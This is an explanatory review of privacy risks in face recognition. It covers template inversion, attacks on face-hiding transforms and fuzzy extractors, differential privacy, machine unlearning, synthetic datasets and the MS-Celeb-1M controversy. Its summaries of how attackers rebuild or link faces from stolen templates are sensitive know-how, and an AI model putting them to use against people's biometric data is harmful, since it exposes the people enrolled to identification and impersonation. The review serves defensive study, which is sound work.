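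They also showed ten people faces rebuilt from PartialFace templates. Asked whether the reconstruction and a real photo showed the same person, participants said yes 71.5% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because people may also say yes to a lookalike. In a better test, participants chose among three similar-looking people, each shown in two photos. They picked the right person 80.5% of the time for LFW and 81.0% for a celebrity collection, compared with 33% for guessing. People can therefore recognise many of these faces, although ten participants is a small group.

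A thief without a copy of the model can still search for a matching face by sending the model pictures and reading the similarity scores, but this takes far longer. In an attack on PartialFace, about 40% of people became recognisable after 20,000 queries, and the gains slowed beyond 100,000. A service could make such a search impractical by limiting the number of attempts or returning only "match" or "no match".

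### When the thief does not know the model

Embeddings from two models are not interchangeable, because each training run arranges faces on the sphere in its own way. A thief with templates from an unknown system therefore does not know how to interpret them. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) tried to build one program that could reconstruct faces from many models' templates. They trained five small networks, each of which translates one model's templates into inputs for a face generator. A classifier estimates which model's templates a new template most resembles and weights the five translations accordingly.

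The matching threshold allowed one false match per 1,000 comparisons between different people. For templates from the five models used in training, 88% to 99% of reconstructed faces matched the original photo. For templates from seven other models, 25% to 37% did. Four earlier methods, all built for ArcFace templates, reached at most 0.2% on the six of these models they could be tested on, about what chance would give.

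Matching other photos of the same person was harder, with success rates of 41% to 57% for the five known models and 15% to 17% for the seven unknown ones. Covering many models also reduced accuracy. The general method reached 57% on ArcFace templates, compared with 98% for one of the specialised methods. Keeping the model secret therefore helps, but a thief with thousands of templates could still reconstruct many faces. These tests varied the model that made the template, so they do not show how often a rebuilt face would pass a different system.

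### Hiding the picture from the service

Some researchers try to protect users by keeping recognisable pictures from the service. The user's device transforms the photo before sending it, typically by removing the broad areas of light and shade that people see and keeping the fine detail. The service then matches the transformed version. Developers usually test such a system by measuring how closely an attacker can restore the original pixels.

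Guo and Du (2026) argue in *FaceLinkGen* that privacy shouldn't be judged by how well an attacker can restore the original photo. Two photos of the same person can differ in almost every pixel, so an attacker can identify someone without restoring any particular photo. They trained a network to predict, from a transformed photo, the embedding that an ordinary face recognition model gives for the original. Training used about 90,000 photos of 10,000 people, took less than two hours on one graphics processor and cost $0.80 to $1.60. The attacker needs to run the transformation on chosen photos, which is realistic because the transformation happens on the user's device.

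The attack worked on all three systems tested, PartialFace, MinusFace and FracFace. Its accuracy in determining whether a transformed photo and an ordinary one showed the same person was about 99%, compared with 99.8% for two ordinary photos. A generator then made new faces from the recovered embeddings. Face++, a commercial verification service, accepted 90% to 99% of these faces at its strictest threshold, which allows one false match in 100,000. Amazon's service accepted 92% to 99%.

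Guo and Du then assumed an attacker who could not run the transformation and had only 30 pairs of original and transformed photos, for checking results. They guessed from the look of the pictures that all three systems kept fine detail, so they trained one network on photos with a blurred copy subtracted. That network matched faces with 92% to 96% accuracy on all three systems. Face++ accepted at least one of five generated faces for about 95% of people, but Amazon's service did so for 45% to 57%. The attack may not work on a system that hides faces differently, and the three tested are academic designs, not commercial products.

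The service must be able to recognise the user from the data it receives. If it can do so without a secret, anyone else who obtains that data can too.

### Encryption and the international standard

If an operator encrypts its templates, a thief who copies the database without the key cannot rebuild faces from them. But an ordinary system must decrypt a template to compare it, so it keeps the key somewhere. In *Model Inversion Attacks Meet Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors*, Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena (2025) point out that encryption gives no protection when the thief takes everything the system has stored, including the key.

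Encrypted matching lets the server compare faces without decrypting them. Guo and Du recommend it as one way forward and cite a 2020 system that needs 2.83 milliseconds per pair of faces. That is fast enough to check one person against one template, but searching a million templates one after another would take about 47 minutes, so large galleries need faster methods or many machines.

According to Guo and Du, ISO/IEC 24745, the international standard on protecting biometric information, requires that nobody can link two protected templates of the same person across databases. It does not address a search that starts from an ordinary photo, probably because the service itself has to match new photos to stored templates. Someone with a picture of an employee could therefore look for her in a stolen database that meets this requirement.

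### Fuzzy extractors

Websites protect passwords by storing a hash, a scrambled value that is easy to compute and impractical to reverse. Hashing face embeddings in the same way would stop the system from recognising anyone, because two photos of a face never produce exactly the same embedding, and a tiny change to the input gives a completely different hash.

A fuzzy extractor is a cryptographic method that gets round this by producing a repeatable secret from a noisy measurement. It stores a hash of the secret and some public "helper" data for correcting the noise. One published design for faces, Facial-FE, uses a lattice, a regular arrangement of points in many dimensions. At enrolment it finds the lattice point c nearest to the embedding x, and stores the offset s = c − x. When the employee returns with a slightly different embedding x′, the system adds the offset:

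x′ + s = c + (x′ − x)

If the difference between the two photos is small, the nearest lattice point is still c. The system subtracts s from c to recover x exactly and checks the hash of x against the stored one.

Prabhakar and colleagues found that the offset leaks information about the person. It gives the position of the embedding relative to the nearest lattice point, which is informative because real faces are not spread evenly. They trained a diffusion model on public photos and their offsets to generate a face from an offset alone, then tested it on people who were not in its training data. FaceNet, the model whose embeddings they attacked, accepted 61% to 99.8% of the generated faces as the original person, depending on the lattice and the photo collection.

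Choosing a random lattice point instead of the nearest one cut the success rate of an older attack to 0.8%, but the new attack still reached 66.5%, because the attacker can remove most of the randomness by subtracting the lattice point nearest to the offset. As with the training defences in the previous section, the success rate was low because the older attack was weak.

Another design draws a new random lattice for each enrolment and stores A·b + x, where A is a public table of random numbers and b is the secret. An attacker can multiply the stored value by a matrix that cancels A, which leaves equations in x alone. With the settings tested, one enrolment gives 120 equations for 180 unknowns, but a second enrolment of the same photo brings the total to 240, enough to solve for x. Prabhakar and colleagues recovered the exact embedding this way for all 1,000 photos they tried. The attack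 could work in practice if two services enrolled the same passport photo with the same model.

### The proposed repair

In 2025 Prabhakar and colleagues proposed a lattice-based repair called L2FE-Hash. In their 2026 revision they proposed a different one, Snapper-FE, which stores no offset. It splits the embedding into 21 blocks of 24 numbers, rounds each block to the nearest lattice point, and stores only a hash of each rounded block and the key for that hash. It accepts a new photo if at least four of the 21 hashes match. The new attack did no better than guessing against Snapper-FE.

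The protection makes recognition less accurate. On LFW, the share of genuine users accepted fell from 94.5% to 89.4%, and the share of strangers accepted rose from 1.2% to 5.4%. Taking several photos at login and using the majority result raised the first figure to over 92% and lowered the second to under 2%. Accepting even 2% of strangers would be far too many for a border or a bank, and it makes it easy for someone with a stolen database to find a stranger's face that passes.

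The security proof assumes that each rounded block is hard to guess, and the team leaves measuring this on real faces to future work. Their error rates cast doubt on it. Strangers passed at least 4% of the time, and each needed four matching blocks, so a stranger matches at least 0.16 of the 21 blocks on average, or about 0.8%. At least one block must therefore have no more than about seven bits of unpredictability, whereas the proof needs more than 30 bits per block at the hash length they used. A thief could hash the blocks of many thousands of public faces with the stored keys and see which ones match. Each match would reveal a block's rounded value, and enough matches would give a rough copy of the template. The attack that failed against Snapper-FE instead feeds the hashes directly to the face generator.

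### General-purpose image encoders

Many companies store embeddings from image models that were not trained for face recognition. They use the embeddings to find duplicate pictures or forged documents, sometimes because the law or their own policy bars them from using face recognition. George, Yeh and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in *From Measurement to Mitigation*. The researchers work at Persona Identities, an identity-verification company with a commercial interest in the results.

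A simple program was trained on photos of 320 people to extract whatever identity information the embeddings contained, then tested on 80 other people. The table gives the share of genuine pairs recognised at a threshold meant to allow one false match in 10,000.

| Model | CelebA photos | VGGFace2 photos |
|---|---|---|
| ArcFace (face recognition) | 94.0% | 79.6% |
| CLIP, trained on pictures and captions | 19.8% | 14.1% |
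| SSCD, trained to detect copied images | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| DINOv3, trained on pictures without labels | 6.8% | 5.6% |
| DINOv2, trained on pictures without labels | 5.7% | 1.6% |

CLIP's embeddings therefore contain some identity information, though much less than those of a face recognition model. The figures are rough, because the CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of different people, too few to measure a rate of one in 10,000. George and colleagues also tried four template inversion attacks, including DiffMI. These succeeded 67% to 100% of the time on ArcFace embeddings, but at most a few per cent of the time on the others. The attacks were designed for face recognition models, so a method built for CLIP might do better.

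Removing the directions in which people's average embeddings differ most reduced the remaining signal. For CLIP, it fell from 14.1% to 2.3% on VGGFace2, but only from 19.8% to 13.0% on CelebA. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ordinary objects hardly changed.

### What a stolen template database exposes

Le and Carlsson note that an attacker who rebuilds the faces in a template database learns who belongs to the group, which could be a clinic's patients or the people on a police watchlist. Names or usernames are often stored beside the templates, so the attacker may not need the faces to learn this. A copy of the backbone contains no list of enrolled people, and the membership experiments showed that it gives only weak evidence about who was in the training data.

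The thief can also use the right model to compute embeddings for social media photos and compare them with the stolen templates, without reconstructing any faces. They can directly compare two databases that use the same model, linking a person's records at a gym with those at an employer, for example. Different protection schemes did not prevent such matching in Guo and Du's tests. Given a transformed photo, their method found another photo of the same person, transformed by the same or a different system, 72% to 83% of the time, compared with 88% for ordinary photos.

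A template also helps an attacker impersonate the enrolled person. Le and Carlsson describe generating a face that the attacked system accepts as that person but that looks like somebody else, so a guard would notice nothing odd. The method requires the face to match the person on the attacked system but not on a second system. Many systems check that a live person is in front of the camera, but Prabhakar and colleagues cite research that defeated such checks.

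Wang and colleagues list several leaks of biometric databases, including a 2019 breach of Biostar 2, a system used by banks, police and defence firms. After a breach, an operator can switch to a new model and enrol everyone again, which makes the stolen templates useless for logging in, but the thief can still reconstruct faces from them.

The contrast with stolen weights disappears if the weights include the classification head, which in an ArcFace model works much like a template database for people who never enrolled. A thief could apply template inversion to the head's columns, so developers have a strong reason to delete the head before sharing a model.

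## Tests of ways to limit what a model keeps or passes on

Deleting the head leaves the backbone unchanged, including whatever it learned about the training identities. A developer can limit what the backbone learns about them by using differential privacy during training, try to remove it afterwards with machine unlearning, or train on generated faces instead of real photographs. Adding more people to the training set also weakens the membership signal, but it guarantees nothing and requires collecting more faces.

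### The guarantee in differential privacy

Differential privacy compares two training runs, one on data that includes a given photo and one on the same data without it. Training has random elements, so each run could produce many different models. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every set S of possible models,

P(model falls in S, with the photo) ≤ e^ε × P(model falls in S, without the photo) + δ

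and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. A small ε means that the two runs produce nearly the same spread of models. The other number, δ, is a tiny allowance for failure.

This definition limits every membership test. Let S be all the models for which a test answers "yes, the photo was in the training data". The probability on the left is then the test's detection rate, and the one on the right is its false-alarm rate:

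detection rate ≤ e^ε × false-alarm rate + δ

The table applies this to a test that wrongly flags 1% of outsiders, leaving out δ.

| ε | Most members that any test can catch |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 4 | 55% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the formula gives 2,981%, which is above 100% and so sets no limit. The 99.97% figure comes from applying the swapped version of the definition to the answer "no".

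The same factor limits how far a test can move the odds for one person. Suppose a private individual has a one in 4,000 chance of being in the data, and the guarantee covers all of that person's photos. A positive test at ε = 1 can raise that chance to at most about one in 1,500. At ε = 8, the limit is 43%.

These are ceilings for the best possible test, run by someone who has all the weights and knows every other photo in the training set. Known tests do much worse. Öztürk and Marcel reached an AUC of at most 0.80 on models trained on photos of 100,000 people, and at that AUC a test would catch about 13% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate. Those models had no protection, yet a guarantee with ε = 2.6 would permit the same rate. A guarantee with ε = 8 therefore promises less protection against known tests than unprotected models already seem to provide, although it also covers tests that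 nobody has invented yet.

### Clipping and noise

In ordinary training, the software works out, for each photo in a batch, the change to the weights that would reduce the loss on that photo. This change is the photo's gradient, and the software applies the average over the batch. The usual private version of training, from Abadi and colleagues' *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2016), first clips each gradient, shrinking it to a fixed length C if it is longer. It then sums the gradients and adds random noise, with standard deviation σC, to every number in the total.

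Clipping limits how far any one picture can move the weights, even an unusual one such as the actor's childhood photo. The noise hides whether that picture was in the training data. Each training step weakens the privacy guarantee, so longer training gives a larger ε.

Differentially private training loses accuracy because the network is so large. Noise with standard deviation σC on each of 62 million weights, the size of Deng and colleagues' backbone, has a total length of about 7,900σC. Each photo's gradient is clipped to length C, so a batch of 512 photos can contribute at most 512C. With σ = 1, the noise is at least 15 times as long as the signal in every step. The noise points in a new random direction each time and partly cancels out, while updates for features that help with many faces add up in the same direction. Features that help with only a few photos tend to get lost, which is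 why Feldman's theory predicts the largest loss of accuracy for people with little data.

The classification head makes this worse for face recognition than for a task with ten categories. MS1MV3 has about 5.2 million photos of 93,000 people, so one pass through it in batches of 512 takes about 10,000 steps. A person with 55 photos strongly affects their own column in at most 55 of those steps, contributing at most 55C in total. Noise enters the column at every step, and with σ = 1 it accumulates to a length of about 2,300C.

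### Protecting a photo or a person

A developer who reports a differential privacy ε should say whether it covers a single photo or everything the model learned from one person. A photographer with rights in one portrait needs only the first guarantee, while an actor whose face appears in many photos needs the second.

A guarantee of ε for one photo becomes kε for k photos together. If each photo has ε = 1, a person with 55 photos has ε = 55, and e^55 is a 24-digit number. The bound then allows a test to identify that person with near certainty. To promise ε = 1 for the person in this way, the developer would need an ε of about 0.018 for each photo.

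Alternatively, the software can combine all of a person's photos into one gradient and clip it, so that 55 photos count no more than one. The training set then has 93,000 protected units instead of 5.2 million, and the same amount of noise is much larger relative to the signal. *Picture the Epsilon* (2026) aims for privacy guarantees that cover a whole identity in images.

### What researchers have tried on faces

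Accuracy figures for large face recognition models trained with clipping and noise are hard to find, so nobody can yet say how much differential privacy would reduce their accuracy. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *FaceMAE*, note that differential privacy has worked on easy data such as handwritten digits, but they consider it unsuitable for generating large face datasets because the resulting pictures are of little use for training.

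Two face recognition studies add the noise to the photos instead. *Privacy Preserving Face Recognition Utilizing Differential Privacy* (2020) represents each face in the training and test photos as a mixture of standard patterns and adds noise to that representation. Accuracy fell from 85% to 79% at ε = 8. The paper treats any ε up to 9 as acceptable, but the privacy guarantee at ε = 8 would still allow a test to identify almost every member of the training set.

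*Privacy-Preserving Face Recognition with Learnable Privacy Budgets in Frequency Domain* (2022) splits a photo into coarse and fine patterns and learns how much noise to add to each. A model trained on noisy copies of two large collections, VGGFace2 and MS1M, kept high accuracy. Because the model could still learn which pictures show the same person, the noisy copies still contain information that identifies people, even if nobody can recognise anyone in them by eye.

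### Removing someone after training

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The surest way is to delete that data and train again from the start, which *CURE* (2025) calls exact unlearning. Retraining a face recognition model takes computing time, and every customer would also have to compute new templates for everyone enrolled.

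Zakharov (2025), in *Face Identity Unlearning for Retrieval via Embedding Dispersion*, describes a scheme that needs less computation. It divides the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. After a deletion request, the developer retrains only the model that used the person's photos. But splitting a 100,000-person collection into ten shards would leave 10,000 people in each, and Öztürk and Marcel's membership test was almost perfect at that size, so the people who remained would be exposed to it.

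Deleting the actor's column from the classification head is quick but achieves little. It helps if the developer has published the head, because nobody can then match her photo to that column. But it leaves the backbone unchanged, and Feldman and Zhang's results suggest that most of the memorising happens there.

Approximate methods briefly adjust the trained model instead. Gradient ascent reverses ordinary training to raise the loss on the person's photos. Random labelling trains the model to assign those photos to other people, and fine-tuning continues training on everyone else's photos. None of these methods comes with a proof that the information is gone, so researchers have to test whether it is.

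### How researchers check that a model has forgotten

*Damnatio Memoriae* (Öztürk, Krivokuća Hahn and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two meanings of forgetting a person. A model can match one that never trained on the person, or it can become unable to recognise them. Most tests have measured the first. Choi and Na's 2023 benchmarks, MUFAC and MUCAC, measure how well a model classifies the age and other attributes of faces. A separate classifier is then applied to the model's losses to test whether the forgotten photos can still be distinguished from photos it never trained on.

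*Machine Unlearning in Low-Dimensional Feature Subspace* (2026) used 80,000 photos of 200 people to test methods for making a model forget one of them. Several approximate methods easily matched a model retrained without that person when they could also use the photos of the other 199. The model only had to choose among 200 fixed identities, so the result is weak evidence of how these methods would work on a backbone that has to compare people it wasn't trained on.

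*RULER* (2026) examined the internal outputs of a model trained only to classify gender, from 4,324 photos of 158 people, and found that they still carried information about identity. On a scale where 0.5 means no trace, the people chosen for removal scored 0.94 when they made up 1% of the data. Trying to remove them with gradient ascent or fine-tuning left most of that trace in place. The experiment had only five runs, too few for any of the differences to reach statistical significance.

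Zakharov used face search to test whether a model had forgotten particular people. He trained a strong face model further on a celebrity collection, picked ten people and applied several unlearning methods. He then searched a gallery for each of them, using photos held back from the unlearning.

| Method | Photos assigned to the right person's class | Right person first in a search | Average cosine between a person's photos |
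|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 98.2% | 98.2% | 0.62 |
| Random labelling | 0.0% | 98.2% | 0.62 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 98.2% | 0.61 |
| Zakharov's dispersion method | 0.8% | 67.4% | 0.09 |

Random labelling reduced class accuracy, the usual measure of forgetting, to zero for the ten people. Their photos still lay close together in the model's embedding space, which is enough for a face search to find them. A developer could therefore show an auditor a class accuracy of zero for a person whom the deployed system finds as easily as before.

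Other tests can also miss information that a model keeps after unlearning. Öztürk and colleagues' review cites work in which a dishonest provider passed unlearning checks while keeping the information it was supposed to remove, and work in which researchers reconstructed deleted examples from the weights of the "unlearned" model.

### Recognising people who were never there

Even perfect unlearning leaves a person recognisable, because a good model recognises people it was not trained on. Öztürk and colleagues trained a model on 100,000 people and tested it on 1,000 others. At a threshold that wrongly matched one in 10,000 pairs of photos of different people, it correctly matched 91.2% of pairs showing the same person. Retraining can therefore satisfy someone who wants a company to stop using her pictures, but it won't stop the company's cameras from recognising her.

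The second aim requires deliberately damaging the model. Zakharov's dispersion method penalises similarity between photos of the same person until their embeddings scatter. Öztürk and colleagues compared it with other approaches, including two of their own, extended CosFace and the orthonormal frame. Extended CosFace treats each photo of the person as if it showed somebody different. The orthonormal frame gives each photo a fixed target direction, nearly at right angles to all the others. They also tried NegGrad+, a general unlearning method that raises the loss on the chosen people and lowers it on everyone else.

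The model was tuned on 80% of each person's photos and tested on the rest. The last column of the table covers people who were not in the training data and whom the model was not meant to forget. It gives the share of searches that found them in a gallery of more than 50,000 people, at a strict threshold.

| Method | Forgotten people matched, photos used in forgetting | Forgotten people matched, new photos | Other people found in a search |
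|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.2% | 91.2% | 74.4% |
| NegGrad+ | 99.8% | 82.9% | 0.5% |
| Zakharov's method, hard version | 9.7% | 12.8% | 64.9% |
| Extended CosFace | 0.1% | 23.2% | 68.3% |
| Orthonormal frame | 0.0% | 10.6% | 55.3% |

NegGrad+ nearly destroyed the search function and made the people chosen for removal easier to match on the photos it used. *CURE*, which needs no identity labels, cut the share of training people found in a search from 90.2% to 13.7%. The specialised methods did remove the chosen people, but searches for other people got worse as the number removed grew. When Öztürk and colleagues removed 5,000 people instead of 1,000, the share of other people found in a search fell to 58.0% with the hard dispersion method and to 29.5% with the orthonormal frame.

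An operator who still knows which stored photos show a forgotten person can partly undo the forgetting by averaging the photos' embeddings into one template. With extended CosFace, 12% of new photos of forgotten people matched a single old photo, but 95% matched the averaged template. With the orthonormal frame, the figures were 1% and 27%. The operator therefore also has to delete the old templates.

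These methods also need several labelled photos of the person. Someone who was never in the training set would have to provide photos to become unrecognisable, and would then have trouble with any phone or airport gate that used the altered model.

Another approach makes it easier for people to withdraw their photos before the next training run. Muhammed, Medvedev and Gonçalves (2025), in *VOIDFace*, cut each photo into patches around features such as the eyes and mouth. They combine each patch with a random pattern, so the data any one institution stores looks like noise. A trusted third party keeps the pattern and can stop releasing it when a person withdraws, which makes the stored pieces useless. The scheme depends on that third party and on training machines not keeping the patches they reconstruct, and it does not affect models already trained.

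### Training on people who do not exist

To make synthetic data, a developer trains a generator on real faces and uses it to produce many pictures of each of thousands of invented people. The developer then trains the recogniser on those pictures. Wu, Singh and colleagues (*Vec2Face+ for Face Dataset Generation*, 2025) built a generator that turns a list of 512 numbers into a face. They trained it on WebFace4M, about four million web photos of 200,000 people.

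The researchers invent each person by drawing 512 numbers at random. Random directions in 512 dimensions are nearly always far apart, so they could draw four million without any two having a cosine above 0.3. They then vary each list of numbers slightly to get 50 pictures of the same person, and use a second program to turn the head sideways in some of them. They compare each picture's embedding with the average embedding of every real person in WebFace4M, and drop the picture if any cosine exceeds 0.4.

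The table gives the average accuracy of the resulting recognisers on five standard tests, and the share of genuine pairs they matched on a harder test, IJB-C, at a false match rate of one in 10,000. CASIA-WebFace is a 2014 collection of real photos. DigiFace-1M is a synthetic set made with computer graphics instead of a trained generator.

| Training data | Images | Average of five tests | IJB-C |
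|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Face+, 10,000 people | 0.5 million | 93.89% | 85.75% |
| Vec2Face+, 300,000 people | 12 million | 94.93% | 88.28% |
| DigiFace-1M | 1 million | 83.45% | 6.10% |
| CASIA-WebFace (real) | 0.49 million | 94.79% | 83.44% |
| WebFace4M (real) | 4 million | 97.23% | 96.84% |

In Wu and colleagues' comparison, their two largest sets, of four million and 12 million images, were the first synthetic sets to beat CASIA-WebFace on the average of five tests. The smaller set averaged 94.88%, but it has about eight times as many images as CASIA-WebFace. Recognisers trained on either set made nearly twice as many errors as one trained on WebFace4M, the collection used to train the generator. Results also varied between tests, and the smaller set reached only 68.81% on IJB-C.

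Recognisers trained on Wu and colleagues' synthetic faces had larger gaps in accuracy between demographic groups. On pairs of identical twins, where guessing gives 50%, a recogniser trained on their best synthetic set scored 50.15%, compared with 64.20% for one trained on WebFace4M. The generator must make invented people look unlike each other, which excludes relatives, so the recogniser never has to learn to tell similar people apart.

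*Beyond Real Faces* (Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 25 synthetic datasets and found a similar gap between the best synthetic and best real datasets. On three of the standard tests, training on the best synthetic set, VariFace, gave an average of 97.22%, compared with 99.14% for the best real set. VariFace's makers had not released it.

### Real faces among the synthetic ones

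A generator can reproduce people from its training data. Tinsley, Czajka and Flynn (2021), in *This Face Does Not Exist... But It Might Be Yours!*, looked for signs of this in StyleGAN2, a generator trained on 70,000 Flickr portraits. They paired real portraits with each other and with generated faces, and measured the similarity of each pair with five face recognition programs. With ArcFace and SphereFace, the generated faces were more similar to the real ones than the real ones were to each other. Two other programs gave the opposite result, and the most accurate of the five showed no difference.

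This is weak evidence of leakage. The team set the generator to favour fairly typical faces, which are somewhat similar to everyone's. They also made no comparison with real portraits that the generator had not trained on, which would have shown whether the similarity came from leakage or from the faces being typical.

Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024), in *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, searched six synthetic face datasets for individual leaks. They compared every synthetic picture with every real photo used to train the generator, and examined the 1,500 most similar pairs from each dataset. They discarded pictures of children, whom both software and people find hard to tell apart, and pictures without a proper face. They counted a pair as a leak only if several observers all agreed.

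The study found real people from the training data in all six synthetic datasets it tested. Some synthetic pictures closely resembled a particular training photo, while others showed the same person in a different pose or lighting. One of the datasets, DCFace, still had leaks even though its makers had filtered out pictures that were too similar to the training photos. The study gives examples but no leakage rate, so it does not show how many people are affected.

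### Why a match is weak evidence

Almost every synthetic image in that study had a training photo similar enough to count as the same person, at a threshold that allows one false match in 10,000. Most of those matches probably happened by chance. CASIA-WebFace, which was used to train several of the generators, has about 494,000 photos, and a completely new face would match about 49 of them by chance at that threshold. Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel warned against relying on the scores, partly for this reason, and used human observers.

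Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, confirmed the problem on nine synthetic datasets. At a threshold of one false match in 1,000 comparisons, nearly all the synthetic images "matched" someone in CASIA-WebFace and in WebFace4M, even when the generator had never used that collection. The result also depended heavily on the recogniser. For one pairing of a synthetic and a real dataset, 0.3% of images matched with one recogniser and 97.4% with another.

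Their alternative finds the most similar real photo for each synthetic picture, and the most similar photo of a different person for each real photo. The score is 100 times the chance that a random synthetic picture is closer to its match than a random real photo is to its own. It works like an AUC, so 50 means that synthetic faces are no closer to real people than real people are to each other. They averaged the similarities from five recognisers and calculated the score both for single pictures and for each person's average embedding.

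| Synthetic set | Compared with | Link to that set | Score, pictures | Score, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CemiFace | WebFace4M | Shaped the invented identities | 53.7 | 93.3 |
| SFace2 | CASIA-WebFace | Trained the generator | 29.7 | 68.5 |
| IDNet | CASIA-WebFace | Trained the generator | 26.1 | 57.1 |
| DCFace | CASIA-WebFace | Trained the generator | 20.4 | 43.4 |
| IDiff-Face | WebFace4M | None | 26.8 | 47.6 |

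The team looked into CemiFace's score and found that five of the 55 pictures of each invented person were copies of real photographs. Without the copies, the score for people was still about 89. The generator had been trained on CASIA-WebFace, but the leak unexpectedly came from WebFace4M, which supplied the real faces used to guide what kind of person it drew. Checking only the generator's training data would have missed the leak.

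The score is an average, so it can miss a few badly exposed people in a large dataset. DCFace and IDiff-Face both score below 50, although Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel found recognisable training people in them. A developer who wants to release a synthetic dataset needs both the average score and a search for the worst cases.

### Rebuilding photos from fragments

*FaceMAE* tests training on pictures that still correspond to real people but have most of the original photo removed. The method divides each photo into squares, deletes 75% of them at random, and fills the gaps with a network trained on about four million complete face photos. Wang and colleagues rebuilt CASIA-WebFace this way and trained a recogniser on the result.

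| Training data | LFW | Frontal against profile | 30-year age gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photos | 99.35% | 94.38% | 94.73% |
| Photos with 75% deleted | 95.23% | 79.02% | 74.13% |
| Photos rebuilt by *FaceMAE* | 99.23% | 90.80% | 90.25% |

Accuracy fell only slightly on easy pairs, but errors nearly doubled on the age test. The risk that someone with a real photo could find the same person in the rebuilt dataset fell by only around 20%. Torp and colleagues' experiment with deleted pixels suggests that the surviving quarter of a face may well be enough to identify someone. The rebuilt dataset also keeps one folder for each real person, and a recogniser trained on it still has a column for each of them in its classification head.

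### Where the consent problem goes

A recogniser trained on generated faces has no column for any real person, and its developer need not hold or share real people's photographs. But building the generator still requires such photographs. Wu and colleagues' generator used four million real pictures of people, and the face model that supplied its 512 numbers was trained on Glint360K, which contains another 17 million. *A Comparative Study on Synthetic Facial Data Generation Techniques for Face Recognition* (2025) reports that Arc2Face, another generator, relied on 42 million real images.

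Borsukiewicz and colleagues' 2025 review recommends synthetic data to avoid consent violations, but notes that many of the generators rely on web collections whose subjects never agreed to the use of their images. A popular alternative, a set of 70,000 Flickr portraits, has permissive licences, but these were granted by whoever posted each picture, who may not be the person in it.

DigiFace-1M comes closest to avoiding the use of photographs without consent. Microsoft built it from scans of 511 people who had consented, but its faces look artificial, and the recogniser trained on it matched only 6.10% of genuine pairs on IJB-C. Digi2Real, a later dataset, made the DigiFace people look more realistic by passing them through Arc2Face, which depends on the 42 million web images. For now, the synthetic datasets that come near the accuracy of real ones depend on photographs of people who were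 not asked for consent. Any of them who wanted their pictures removed would have to trace them through the face model, the generator, the synthetic dataset and every recogniser trained on it.

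## How training faces were collected, and what people think of it

A review of 130 face datasets built over 43 years found that researchers gradually stopped asking the people pictured for consent, according to *Facial recognition study highlights privacy impact* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Deborah Raji, one of the reviewers, attributed this to the amount of data required, which forces developers to gather sensitive information about at least tens of thousands of people.

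### Starting from a list of names

A training set needs many photos of each person, all reliably labelled. Websites about famous people supply both the photos and the labels. *Learning Face Representation from Scratch* (2014), which introduced the CASIA-WebFace dataset, explains that labelling random faces from the internet was nearly impossible, so the researchers turned to the film database IMDb, where every celebrity has a page and often a gallery. They listed the celebrities born between 1940 and 2014 and found 903,304 pictures of the 38,423 who had a main photo. The list could include small children, since it covered births up to the year of the paper.

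*WebFace260M* (2022) describes the same approach on a far larger scale. The team took three million names from IMDb and one million from Microsoft's earlier MS-Celeb-1M collection, then downloaded the Google image search results for each. They named privacy as one of their first concerns.

| Collection | People | Images | Source of the photos | Consent of the people pictured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
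| CASIA-WebFace | 10,575 | 0.5 million | IMDb pages | None obtained |
| VGGFace2 | 9,131 | 3.3 million | Web photos of public figures | None obtained |
| MS-Celeb-1M | About 100,000 | 10 million | Web photos found by name | None obtained |
| MegaFace | 672,057 | 4.8 million faces | Flickr accounts | None obtained |
| WebFace260M | 4 million | 260 million faces | Google image search by name | None reported |
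| WebFace42M, its cleaned subset | 2.06 million | 42.5 million | As above | None reported |

The consent entries for the first four collections come from Dulhanty and Wong.

### MS-Celeb-1M

Microsoft Research released MS-Celeb-1M in 2016 to help develop software that could recognise a million celebrities by name. The paper that introduced it, *MS-Celeb-1M* (2016), noted that existing collections served mainly to train general face features and did not try to cover celebrities. Microsoft published about 10 million pictures of nearly 100,000 people, along with a list of one million names so that other researchers could find pictures of the remaining 900,000. A team from a joint laboratory of the Chinese company SenseTime and the Chinese University of Hong Kong used the list to add about seven million images of 285,000 more people.

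Adam Harvey and Jules LaPlace investigated the collection for their MegaPixels project, which tracked where face datasets came from and who used them. Harvey (2021), in *MS-Celeb-1M (MS1M)*, reports that most of the people pictured were American and British actors, but that many others had jobs that required an online presence. Searching their Wikipedia descriptions for "journalist" returned 798 people and 69,219 pictures. The collection held 107 pictures of the security expert Bruce Schneier and 86 of the journalist Glenn Greenwald. Julie Brill, a former member of the US Federal Trade Commission whose job included protecting consumers' privacy, was on the list of names without pictures.

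Harvey also traced who had used the data by searching for research papers that cited it. Microsoft's licence allowed only non-commercial research, but the papers came from companies including IBM, Hitachi, Alibaba, SenseTime and Megvii. SenseTime and Megvii also supplied equipment to officials in Xinjiang, where China was detaining Uighurs. Researchers linked to Microsoft's Asian laboratory had used the faces in a paper written with staff of a Chinese military university.

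The *Financial Times* reported on this work in April 2019, and Microsoft took the website down the same month without announcing it. In June, the company told the newspaper that an employee who had since left had run the site for academic purposes (Roberts, 2019, *Microsoft Removes Face Recognition Photos Amid Privacy Controversy*). It also said it had removed the site "because the research challenge is over". Microsoft did not, in either explanation, tell researchers who already had the pictures to stop using them.

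### What survived the withdrawal

By 10 June 2019 the full collection was on Academic Torrents, a file-sharing service for research data. People in at least nine countries were distributing it, and others had downloaded it 44 times. That autumn, Imperial College London and the InsightFace project offered a cleaned 25-gigabyte version to entrants in a face recognition contest, with prize money from Huawei. Microsoft's own researchers used the collection in a November 2019 paper and released a smaller version of it.

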